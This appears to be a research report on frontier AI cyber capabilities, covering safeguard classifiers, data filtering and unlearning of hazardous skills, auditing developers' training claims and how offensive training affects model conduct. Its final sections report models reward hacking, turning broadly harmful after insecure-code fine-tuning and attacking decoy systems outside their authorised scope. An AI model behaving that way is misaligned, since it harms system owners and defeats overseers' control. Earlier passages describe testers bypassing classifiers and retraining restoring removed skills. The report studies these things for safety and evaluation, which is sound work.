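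Anthropic could separate the causes by training a copy of Opus 5 on cyber tasks and repeating the four tests. If the copy caught up with Mythos 5 on complete exploits, the missing training would be enough to explain the gap. OpenAI's comparisons of its cyber models with their parent models are closer to this experiment, and the clearest benefit there was also in exploit development. I think leaving out cyber tasks therefore probably held back exploitation in Opus 5, but we cannot work out how much from the published scores.

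### Attacks that need no new exploit

The AI Security Institute's results make the omission of cyber training look less important. The Institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended company networks that it already had access to.

Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts. A newer range, "Doing Life", is similar but has some basic protection, including antivirus software on every machine. No model has finished it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but averaged fewer steps than the two Mythos models. On "Cooling Tower", the industrial control system, it failed to finish but averaged more steps than Mythos 5.

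The contents of the ranges help explain why these results differ from those of the exploit tests. The institute builds the ranges around weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder who finds an administrator's password in a forgotten file does not need to corrupt a browser's memory. Breaking into these networks mostly takes planning and persistence, which long programming tasks also reward.

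Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also tests multi-stage attacks. One possible reason is that the benchmark's networks respond to the attacker, while the institute's ranges do not. Differences between the checkpoints may also have contributed, since the institute tested Opus 5 before it was finished.

Opus 5 without safeguards might be nearly as useful as Mythos 5 to someone attacking a poorly protected business. The difference would matter more to an attacker who needed a new way into well-maintained software.

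### What the omission is good for

To make Opus 5 safe for public release, Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to those on Fable 5 rather than relying on the omission of cyber training. It then paid outside testers to attack the classifiers. One team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work on other tasks. Two other teams completed none.

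Classifiers can restrict what the public gets from a model far more than leaving out training has done. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the vulnerabilities on CyberGym with its classifiers off and 1.0% with them on. With them on, it also made no progress on any Firefox target. (Anthropic later dropped CyberGym because the best models were close to the maximum score, so there is no matching figure for Opus 5.)

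Leaving out cyber training also limits what a thief could do with a stolen model. Someone who stole the parameters of Opus 5 could run it without the classifiers, but it would still be weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The thief could try to make up the difference with further training, as the small-model experiments suggest, but that would take some expertise and suitable tasks.

A weaker model can also have lighter safeguards. Anthropic expects the classifiers on Opus 5 to trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, partly because the Opus 5 classifiers let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. When they trigger, Anthropic's own apps pass the request to Opus 4.8. That model offers little help with exploitation, since it achieved full code execution in only 2 of its 410 attempts on ExploitBench.

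The advantage may not last long. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8, and both were trained without cyber tasks. Even so, the number of full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. If the next general-purpose models improve at a similar rate, leaving those tasks out will delay when they reach Mythos 5's level by months at most.

Later models such as Opus 5.5 could show whether this is happening, but only if Anthropic repeats the same tests without safeguards and states whether it again avoided cyber tasks. Safeguards can distort even an unrelated score, as they did for Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench, a test of routine business work. The company that ran the test counted every safeguard intervention as a failure, and Anthropic points out that customers would see better results.

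## Removing a dangerous skill through data filtering and unlearning

Anthropic avoided cyber tasks when it trained Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the models still had what they had learned about hacking in pretraining. Developers who want to go further can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text. They can also try to erase the skill from the finished model (unlearning). A third option is to steer what the model learns from dangerous material into a small group of parameters during training, then delete those parameters.

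Most experiments with data filtering and unlearning concern biology, where the results are fairly encouraging. There is little evidence on cyber skill, and most of it comes from quizzes and text prediction rather than hacking.

### Filtering the training text

A filter scores every document in the pretraining text for how likely it is to contain unwanted material. The developer removes documents that score above a threshold, usually adds harmless ones to keep the amount of training the same, and trains a model from scratch. To measure the filter's effect, the developer also needs an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text. Ideally, the filtered model performs worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous subject and equally well on everything else.

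In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to collect key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strong filter removed the rest. A weaker version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

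The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a harder format that never shows the model the options together. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. In the usual format, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though some unlearning methods lowered the score further. Filtering did not noticeably harm skills outside biology.

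Anthropic got a smaller effect when it filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against the 25% that guessing would score:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

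The unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the test could not have shown a large drop. At the threshold Anthropic chose, no harmless skill fell significantly. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced the model's ability in ordinary chemistry and biology.

It is also hard to define what a filter should remove. Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering, probably because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter that misses very little also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch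 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

One remedy is to remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness, and that filtering worked better in larger models. It warns that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

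Filtering is simplest when the data are already sorted. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how to check whether such an omission keeps the dangerous skill out of the model. The researchers fine-tune the model on some of the missing viruses and test whether the skill it gains extends to others. They also search its internal activity for information about virulence or the effects of mutations, which the model may hold even if its output does not reveal it.

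Filtering a model's training data can't stop it from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered hazardous biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers point out that the user could have done the same search, so the model might add little. That is less reassuring if the model is much better than the user at applying what it finds.

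### Erasing a skill from a finished model

Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering because it starts with a trained model. The developer prepares a "forget" set of texts about the dangerous subject and a "retain" set of ordinary texts. Further training makes the model worse on the forget set while preserving its behaviour on the retain set. Some methods train the model to spread its predictions for the next word of a dangerous text as evenly as possible. Others scramble the internal activity that such a text produces.

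Much of this research goes back to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which supplied a common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous information without revealing it. The paper also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an unlearning method that disturbs the model's internal activity.

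Unlearning works very well when judged by quiz scores. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) reports accuracy of 23.9% to 29.9% on WMDP's cyber questions after each of three unlearning methods, including RMU. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

But a model can score low and still retain the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from small models in several ways, then retrained each one on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model with no biology removed. After RMU, this took 50 training steps, or about 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without articles labelled as biology needed 325 steps, and one trained with a stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 350.

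Even harmless training can undo unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking, one of the stronger unlearning methods, quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own documents might therefore restore the dangerous skill by accident.

Filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining much better than earlier safeguards, which typically failed within a few hundred steps. They still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. That is far more tokens than in Shilov and colleagues' test, but the model was also about 27 times larger. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing power required would not deter a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training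 data may be harder to get than computing power, given what it cost to develop WMDP.

Unlearning can still be useful alongside a filter. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering hazardous questions even when the prompt included the relevant passage. No defence the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

### Confining a skill to removable parameters

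A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls where the model stores it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, sending what the model learned from 20 virology-related words to a chosen part of the network. The researchers deleted that part and then retrained the model on virology. The model's prediction error remained 0.182 higher on hazardous biology but only 0.032 higher on general text.

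Shilov and colleagues improved the method. They reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and sort the training text into dangerous, safe and unlabelled groups. When the model trains on dangerous text, it uses the whole network to predict the next word, but only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on safe text, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the network learns to predict the text without them. Unlabelled text updates all the parameters as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

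Labelling mistakes do less damage with this method than with filtering. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those parameters too. In one test, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens that a filter would have kept in the training data. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model retained about as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from one million.

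They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, it retained less biology than the filtered models, and it took 350 steps to relearn the subject, the same as the strictly filtered model. It retained more of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model, but less than the one with only biology filtered out. It also learned more slowly in general, needing about 5 or 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

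*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each dangerous subject. The developer can delete a module from the public version and keep it in the version for approved customers. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible versions, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

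They measured what remained with a compute ratio, which uses an ordinary model trained on all the data as a yardstick:

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{\text{training the ordinary model needed to match the altered model}}{\text{training the ordinary model received in full}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the altered model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary one. A ratio of 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The table shows averages for models with 800 million parameters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method. The last column shows what remained after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the removed subjects.

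| Method | General text | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looked best before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt had suppressed. GRAM did nearly as well as filtering, and it did better when the researchers withheld half the labels, with a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. The fine-tuning used only half a million tokens, though, and an attacker with more resources would recover more from any of these models.

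The gap between altered and ordinary models grew with model size. In the tests that kept virology and removed the other subjects, filtering left a ratio of 0.67 on the removed subjects at 50 million parameters and 0.42 at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The larger models also seemed harder to retrain, but that is partly because the amount of fine-tuning stayed the same while pretraining grew.

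Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not used it in any production model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has shown that the separation survives post-training, where much of a frontier model's usefulness to an attacker develops.

### Why cyber may be harder than biology

Some biological hazards depend on particular facts, such as which change makes a virus spread more easily. A model cannot easily work out such a fact from general biology, because somebody had to discover it in a laboratory. If only a small share of the training documents contain the fact, removing those documents leaves most of the training data intact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge like this, and less well for general tendencies such as writing toxic text.

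Hacking requires precise knowledge too, but it also requires ordinary programming skill, especially debugging. Even if a filter removed every hacking manual, a model could still learn that skill from millions of ordinary programs. Many documents are also useful for both attack and defence. For example, a public security patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, but it also teaches a model how to repair one.

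*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that its classifier removes text about the dangerous subject, while ideally a filter would remove the text that contributes most to the dangerous skill. These may be much the same in biology, but in cyber the text that contributes most might be well-written systems code that never mentions security.

Research on unlearning code gives some support to this worry, although it mostly concerns particular programs that a model has memorised. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods removed the unwanted code but often made the model considerably worse at programming. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, attribute the difficulty to patterns of computation that unwanted and wanted code share. Their method does less damage, but it adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs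 and leaves the parameters unchanged, so someone who stole the parameters could run the model without the adjustment.

Removing all of a model's programming ability is easier than removing only its offensive cyber skills. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reduced a model's score on a demanding coding test to zero while preserving its ability to solve mathematics problems. A model that can't program would be less useful to hackers, but few customers would want it.

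Some cyber skills are less closely tied to programming, most clearly exploit writing. *Feyospace-v1* describes a model that could reproduce flaws on ExploitBench but get no further towards an exploit. After training on exploit examples, the model achieved 19.1% of the benchmark's steps, up from 13.0%. If such examples improve exploit writing, withholding them should weaken it somewhat. A filter might therefore limit a model's ability to exploit flaws while having little effect on its ability to find them.

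### What tests on cyber skill have found

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It trained a model to do badly on WMDP's offensive cyber questions and well on general computing questions. Scores on the offensive questions fell sharply, while scores on the general ones changed little. But answering questions about attacks is very different from carrying one out, and a model that fails these questions might still find a flaw in a program by reading its code.

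GRAM's results are less encouraging. Roland and colleagues report that the version of the model that kept only virology had compute ratios of 0.07 for the programming language Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity, so cyber was the hardest of the three to remove. Leakage from the cyber module cannot be the main reason, because a comparison model that never trained on the cybersecurity papers still had a ratio of 0.72. That model must have learned most of what it needed to predict those papers from the general text, which included other scientific papers and a lot of code.

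However, this is weak evidence that cyber differs from biology. If the results for each subject vary little between versions of the model, the published averages imply a ratio of roughly 0.7 for virology, only slightly below the figure for cyber. Also, the cyber data were research papers, so the test measured how well a model predicts academic writing about security. The Lisp result shows that a model can lose one programming language and keep the others, but an attacker's main skill is reasoning about what a program does, whatever language it is written in.

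At least one developer has filtered security material out of a model's training data and then tested the model's hacking ability. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical instructions for attackers, then gave the model 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Without a comparison model trained on the unfiltered data, the score can't show how much the filter reduced Beam's hacking ability. The developers also trained Beam to refuse cyber requests, which could have lowered the score by itself. Anthropic's attempt to reduce the cyber skill of Opus 4.7 also lacks a comparison model.

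A proper test of filtering would use two models that are equally good at programming, one trained with security material and one without, and have both look for real flaws and write exploits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* and the GRAM experiments were probably too weak for this, and testing models that can barely hack would provide little evidence of how filtering affects more capable ones.

The test should also include retraining, because a lost cyber skill may be cheaper to restore than a lost biological one. Hazardous biology data are expensive to collect, and checking an answer may take an expert or a laboratory. In security, a program can generate exercises and check the answers, which kept the earlier privilege-escalation experiment cheap. But the small model in that experiment was pretrained on data from which no security material had been filtered, so restoring the skill to a filtered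 model would probably cost more.

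## How an outsider can tell a sought skill from an incidental one

An auditor judging a developer's statement that it did not train a model for cyber offence can learn much more from training records than from test scores, which are easy to get but give little evidence of where the skill came from. Developers guard their training records closely. The auditor also has to establish what the developer is denying, because similar-sounding statements can rule out quite different things.

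### What developers have written

| Wording | Model | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" | Claude Sonnet 5 | Evidence that cyber skill was a leading aim of the training |
| "did not explicitly train" it to have these capabilities | Claude Mythos Preview | Data or tasks that staff chose in order to teach them |
| "did not deliberately train" it on cyber tasks | Claude Opus 5, system card | Tasks that staff knew to be cyber tasks |
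| "intentionally avoided" training it on cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, launch post | Such tasks, or no sign of an effort to keep them out |
| "trained to improve capabilities" on specialised cyber tasks | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Training that only reduced refusals |

"Not optimised" is the weakest denial, because a company could use the phrase truthfully even after giving a model thousands of hacking exercises, if cyber was one aim among many. But in the same sentence of the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic added that any cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". The word "likely" is odd, since Anthropic has the training records, but it may have been sure what it had trained the model on and unsure only about what caused the skill.

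"Not explicitly trained" describes the company's purpose, so it can be true even if staff included security exercises for some other reason. "Intentionally avoided" is the easiest claim to check because it describes something the company did. An auditor can ask what rule staff used to exclude tasks and which tasks they excluded.

OpenAI openly claims that it sought the skill in its statement about GPT-5.6-Cyber, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). This claim also needs checking, because a company selling a security product has a reason to exaggerate how specialised the product is.

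### What scores can show

A high score shows that a model can hack but gives almost no evidence of why it can. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, so an auditor who looked only at scores would have mistaken Sol for the specialist.

An outsider can check whether a model's cyber score is high for its general ability, as in the common-factor model described earlier. In this example, which uses invented figures, an auditor has a general index and a cyber score for six earlier models, none of them trained for cyber.

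| Model | General index | Cyber score | Predicted | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| B | 110 | 24 | 26 | −2 |
| C | 120 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| D | 130 | 36 | 38 | −2 |
| E | 140 | 46 | 44 | +2 |
| F | 150 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| New model | 155 | 71 | 53 | +18 |

The line that best fits models A to F is

$$\text{cyber score}=0.6\times\text{general index}-40$$

so the new model should score 53. It scores 71, which leaves a remainder of 18 points. To see whether chance could explain that, the auditor needs the standard error of the prediction:

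$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}}=2\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{900}{1750}}\approx 2.6$$

Here s is the typical distance between the earlier models' scores and the line, n is the number of earlier models, x₀ is the new model's general index and x̄ is the average index of the earlier models. With only six earlier models, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from roughly 46 to 60. The new model's score of 71 is far outside that range. If the new model followed the same pattern as the others, a remainder this large would occur about once in a thousand cases.

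But the developer may still not have sought the skill. Suppose that, before seeing the score, the auditor thought there was a 20% chance of targeted training, a 20% chance of an ordinary coding programme that happened to contain many security bugs, and a 60% chance of neither. Suppose the chance of a remainder of at least 18 is 50% with targeted training, 25% with the coding programme and 0.1% with neither. Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of such a remainder gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.0006. Dividing each by their total gives a 66% chance of targeted training, 33% of the coding programme and 0.4% of neither. Luck is therefore very unlikely, but there is still about a one in three chance that the developer was not aiming at cyber.

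The remainder also depends on which measure the auditor uses to predict the cyber score. If the new model is unusually good at programming, a coding index might predict a score of 63 and leave only 8 points to explain. Changes to the test software can also affect the remainder. One such change added 7.2 points to Opus 4.6's CyberGym score, which would be enough to use up the whole margin of error in this example.

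### Subskills and checkpoints

The pattern across subskills is somewhat better evidence. Ordinary programming mostly helps with finding flaws, so a jump in exploit writing alone looks more like the result of training for it. So does a jump on only one test format, like that of Muzsai and colleagues' most consistent codebreaking model.

Mythos Preview is a warning against relying on this, because it improved most at exploitation without, on Anthropic's account, any explicit training for it.

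Anthropic saves snapshots of its models, called checkpoints, at various points in training. Comparing checkpoints is more informative because each differs from the one before only by the training in between. If the coding score rises steadily but the exploit score jumps during one week of reinforcement learning, the auditor knows to ask for that week's tasks. The jump alone doesn't prove that the skill was sought, since small gains in reliability can also make success on long tasks rise suddenly.

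Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, makes a related case for examining models before they are finished. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

### Records, goals and retraining

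Records of the training data and tasks show directly what a developer trained a model to do, and the reward rules are especially useful. For example, a reward for reading a file that only the administrator can open is a reward for breaking in, however the task is labelled, while a reward for passing tests after a repair could serve several purposes.

The auditor can't read everything, and a random sample may miss a small set of relevant examples. If 1% of tasks involve writing exploits, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the 486 records that improved the CTF-Dojo models were mixed into a million other examples, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 62% of the time. The records might also have less effect in so large a mix, but the auditor would still do better to search the whole collection for exploit code and security tools, then read the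 results.

Task records may also contain nothing suspicious even when the developer wanted the skill. For example, a company could train ten versions of a model on ordinary programming and release the one that hacks best. To detect this, the auditor would need to see the managers' targets and their discussions about which version to release. Staffing is weaker evidence, because a large security team could be training the model, testing it or protecting the company's own computers.

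Internal messages can also show whether a developer foresaw a skill. According to the Mythos Preview system card, early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Messages from before that date could show whether anyone expected hacking skill in particular, and later ones whether the company tried to raise or lower it, or left it alone.

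Retraining gives the strongest evidence about what caused the exploit skill. The developer returns to a checkpoint from before the suspect tasks and trains again with the same amount of other training in their place. If the skill fails to appear in several such runs, the suspect tasks were probably responsible. This could be very expensive for a frontier model, and although a smaller model would be cheaper, the result might not hold for the larger one.

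Retraining a model without a set of bug-fixing tasks might greatly reduce its hacking skill, even if nobody chose those tasks to teach hacking. Even a perfect retraining experiment therefore would not settle whether the developer wanted the skill. The developer's goals and discussions from the time are better evidence of purpose.

### Ways to reach the wrong answer

An ordinary coding programme whose training tasks include many security bugs can produce scores, task records and retraining results similar to those of targeted cyber training. The auditor should ask how the developer chose the bugs. Suppose 5% of the bugs in the original software projects affect security. If the share in the training tasks is also about 5%, the developer probably chose bugs without regard to security. If it is 40%, a person or a filter favoured security bugs. The filter might only have been meant to select difficult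 bugs, so the auditor would have to read its instructions.

An auditor of a defensive programme, such as Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would find cyber tasks, cyber targets and staff assigned to them. The auditor would be right that Anthropic sought cyber skill, but Anthropic sought it for defence, even though such training is likely to produce some attacking skill too.

A model can also have a sought skill without an unusual score. In the invented example, suppose cyber exercises had raised the score of each of the six earlier models by 10 points. The line would already include those 10 points, so a seventh model with the same exercises would have a remainder of about zero. This could easily happen with OpenAI's general models if they kept the kind of security training that GPT-5.3-Codex had.

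### Have outsiders seen the training records?

Developers tell the public very little about where their training data comes from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a Stanford University research centre that grades developers' openness, gave OpenAI a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* found that Anthropic's documents did not make clear the specific sources of data for Claude 4.

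Outside testers used to get a little more information. For GPT-5, OpenAI provided early checkpoints, selected test results and versions with fewer safeguards. For a 2025 review of a risk report, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the unredacted report, a draft internal review and sample data from its alignment assessments. These materials were useful, but they are not a record of what the models practised in training.

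In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

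METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect information that could help other developers. A report on cyber training would probably face similar redactions, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information as commercially sensitive.

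OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's six-person team will get some of what an auditor of cyber training would want. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with their rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. METR will get checkpoints and records of the model's attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

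But OpenAI is granting this access for other purposes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes terms that limit the initial assessments to alignment and safeguards. Apollo will ask whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour. Transluce, another research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. None of the four is assigned to find out whether OpenAI trained a model for hacking. No title on METR's *Updates* page, which runs to 5 November, concerns that question either.

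The limits would also make it hard to establish whether a skill was sought. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss what they want a model to be good at. Apollo's evaluators need to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, although they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

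Apparently no outside evaluator has published a check of any developer's statement about cyber training. METR's team at Anthropic may be best placed to do one. If it has access to the task lists for Opus 5, it could search them for cyber exercises and report whether Anthropic did avoid such tasks. It could state its conclusion in one sentence, without publishing the tasks.

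## What offensive training does to a model's conduct

An auditor wants to know why a developer trained a model for hacking because the purpose affects who is responsible. The purpose may also affect how the model behaves. A model trained for harmful work might behave worse in unrelated settings, or it might do that work and otherwise behave as before.

Offensive training could make a model's conduct worse in two different ways. The model could become broadly harmful, for example by giving dangerous advice in answer to an everyday question. Or it could leave its scope, meaning the systems that its user has authorised it to attack. A penetration tester hired to attack a bank's website has left his scope if he also breaks into the bank's software supplier, even if he is honest and helpful in everything else he does. The evidence about broad harm comes mostly from fine-tuning experiments in 2025,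 and the evidence about scope from tests and accidents in 2026.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the best-known experiment on broad harm, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant supplying code with vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and other harmful answers to general prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

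Two control groups help explain the result. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so further training on code was not enough to cause the harm. Models fine-tuned on insecure code did not change in this way either when the examples presented the code as educational, so training on flawed code was not enough by itself.

The control suggests that a model learns more from an example than how to write its code. Giving a user code with a hidden flaw is careless or hostile if they asked for ordinary code, but the same code is helpful if they wanted a flawed program for a lesson. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever in the network makes the answer likely. When the user asked for ordinary code, that may include a general tendency to act against people's interests, which then shows up on other subjects.

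*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment. The controls count against the idea that training on anything else causes this erosion, because they also involved further training on a narrow subject. Erosion could still be part of the explanation if it depends on what the new examples imply about how an assistant should treat people.

It is unclear how far this applies to cyber training. A capture-the-flag task openly asks the model to break into a system built for that purpose, so nobody is deceived or harmed. That looks more like the educational control than like slipping flaws into a customer's program. If so, a developer could train a model on thousands of such tasks without making it nastier in general, but training that presents the victims as real and unwilling might worsen its conduct more, even if it taught the same techniques.

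The small-model hacking experiments cannot settle this, because most of them tested nothing outside security. The researchers could easily have asked each model some everyday questions before and after training. They could also have trained one copy on exercises described as authorised tests and another on the same exercises described as burglary.

The wording of the training tasks therefore matters to an auditor, as do the rewards. Two collections of tasks could teach the same exploits and reward the same successes but affect conduct differently, because only one includes a statement that the owner has agreed to the attack.

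### Learning to cheat

A similar problem can arise even when a developer chooses no harmful examples. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when a model learned to cheat on the rewards for coding tasks, the misconduct could spread well beyond coding. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the spread, although the model still learned to cheat. Much as in the educational control, the model practised the same behaviour, but the instructions gave it a different meaning.

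The finding applies more to ordinary programming models than to cyber models, since flawed graders are common in coding tasks. A developer can respond by repairing the grader so that cheating isn't rewarded, or by permitting the cheating to change what it implies. Permission is a limited remedy because a model that has learned to look for loopholes can still use them without permission.

Developers now train against cheating directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in other tasks. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misconduct, but warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

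### Training a model to stay in scope

OpenAI tests for this with the ExploitGym honeypot. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag outside the assigned target, in the software that surrounds the test. One decoy is a package registry (a server that supplies software to other machines) with a flaw that lets an ordinary user take control of it. Reaching the decoy flag takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model that has failed repeatedly at its real task can get a flag by attacking something it has no permission to attack.

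The system card compares two general-purpose models, both without production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem properly in 1.3% of runs.

Figures for the purpose-trained cyber models came later. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. Both were tested without the safety instructions included in customers' versions. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber had no breaches with those instructions. A rate of 0.07% requires at least about 1,300 runs, because a single breach in fewer runs would round to a higher figure. With that many runs, the improvement from GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber is much too large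 to be due to chance.

We can't conclude from these figures that cyber training made Sol better behaved, though they also give no sign that it made Sol worse. The 5.51% breach rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber is about a tenth of the 55.4% for its parent, Sol, but the Sol figure is for the highest reasoning setting, and the reports on the cyber models don't give theirs. The definition of a breach may differ too. The system card counts substantial attacks on the decoy, while Help Net Security describes the later measure as exploiting the out-of-scope service, which might leave out attacks that failed.

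The breach rates of GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are too close to rank. If Astra's true rate were also 0.07%, a thousand runs would contain no breach about half the time. At least on this test, a developer can give a model extra training in exploitation without making it worse than the general model at staying within scope.

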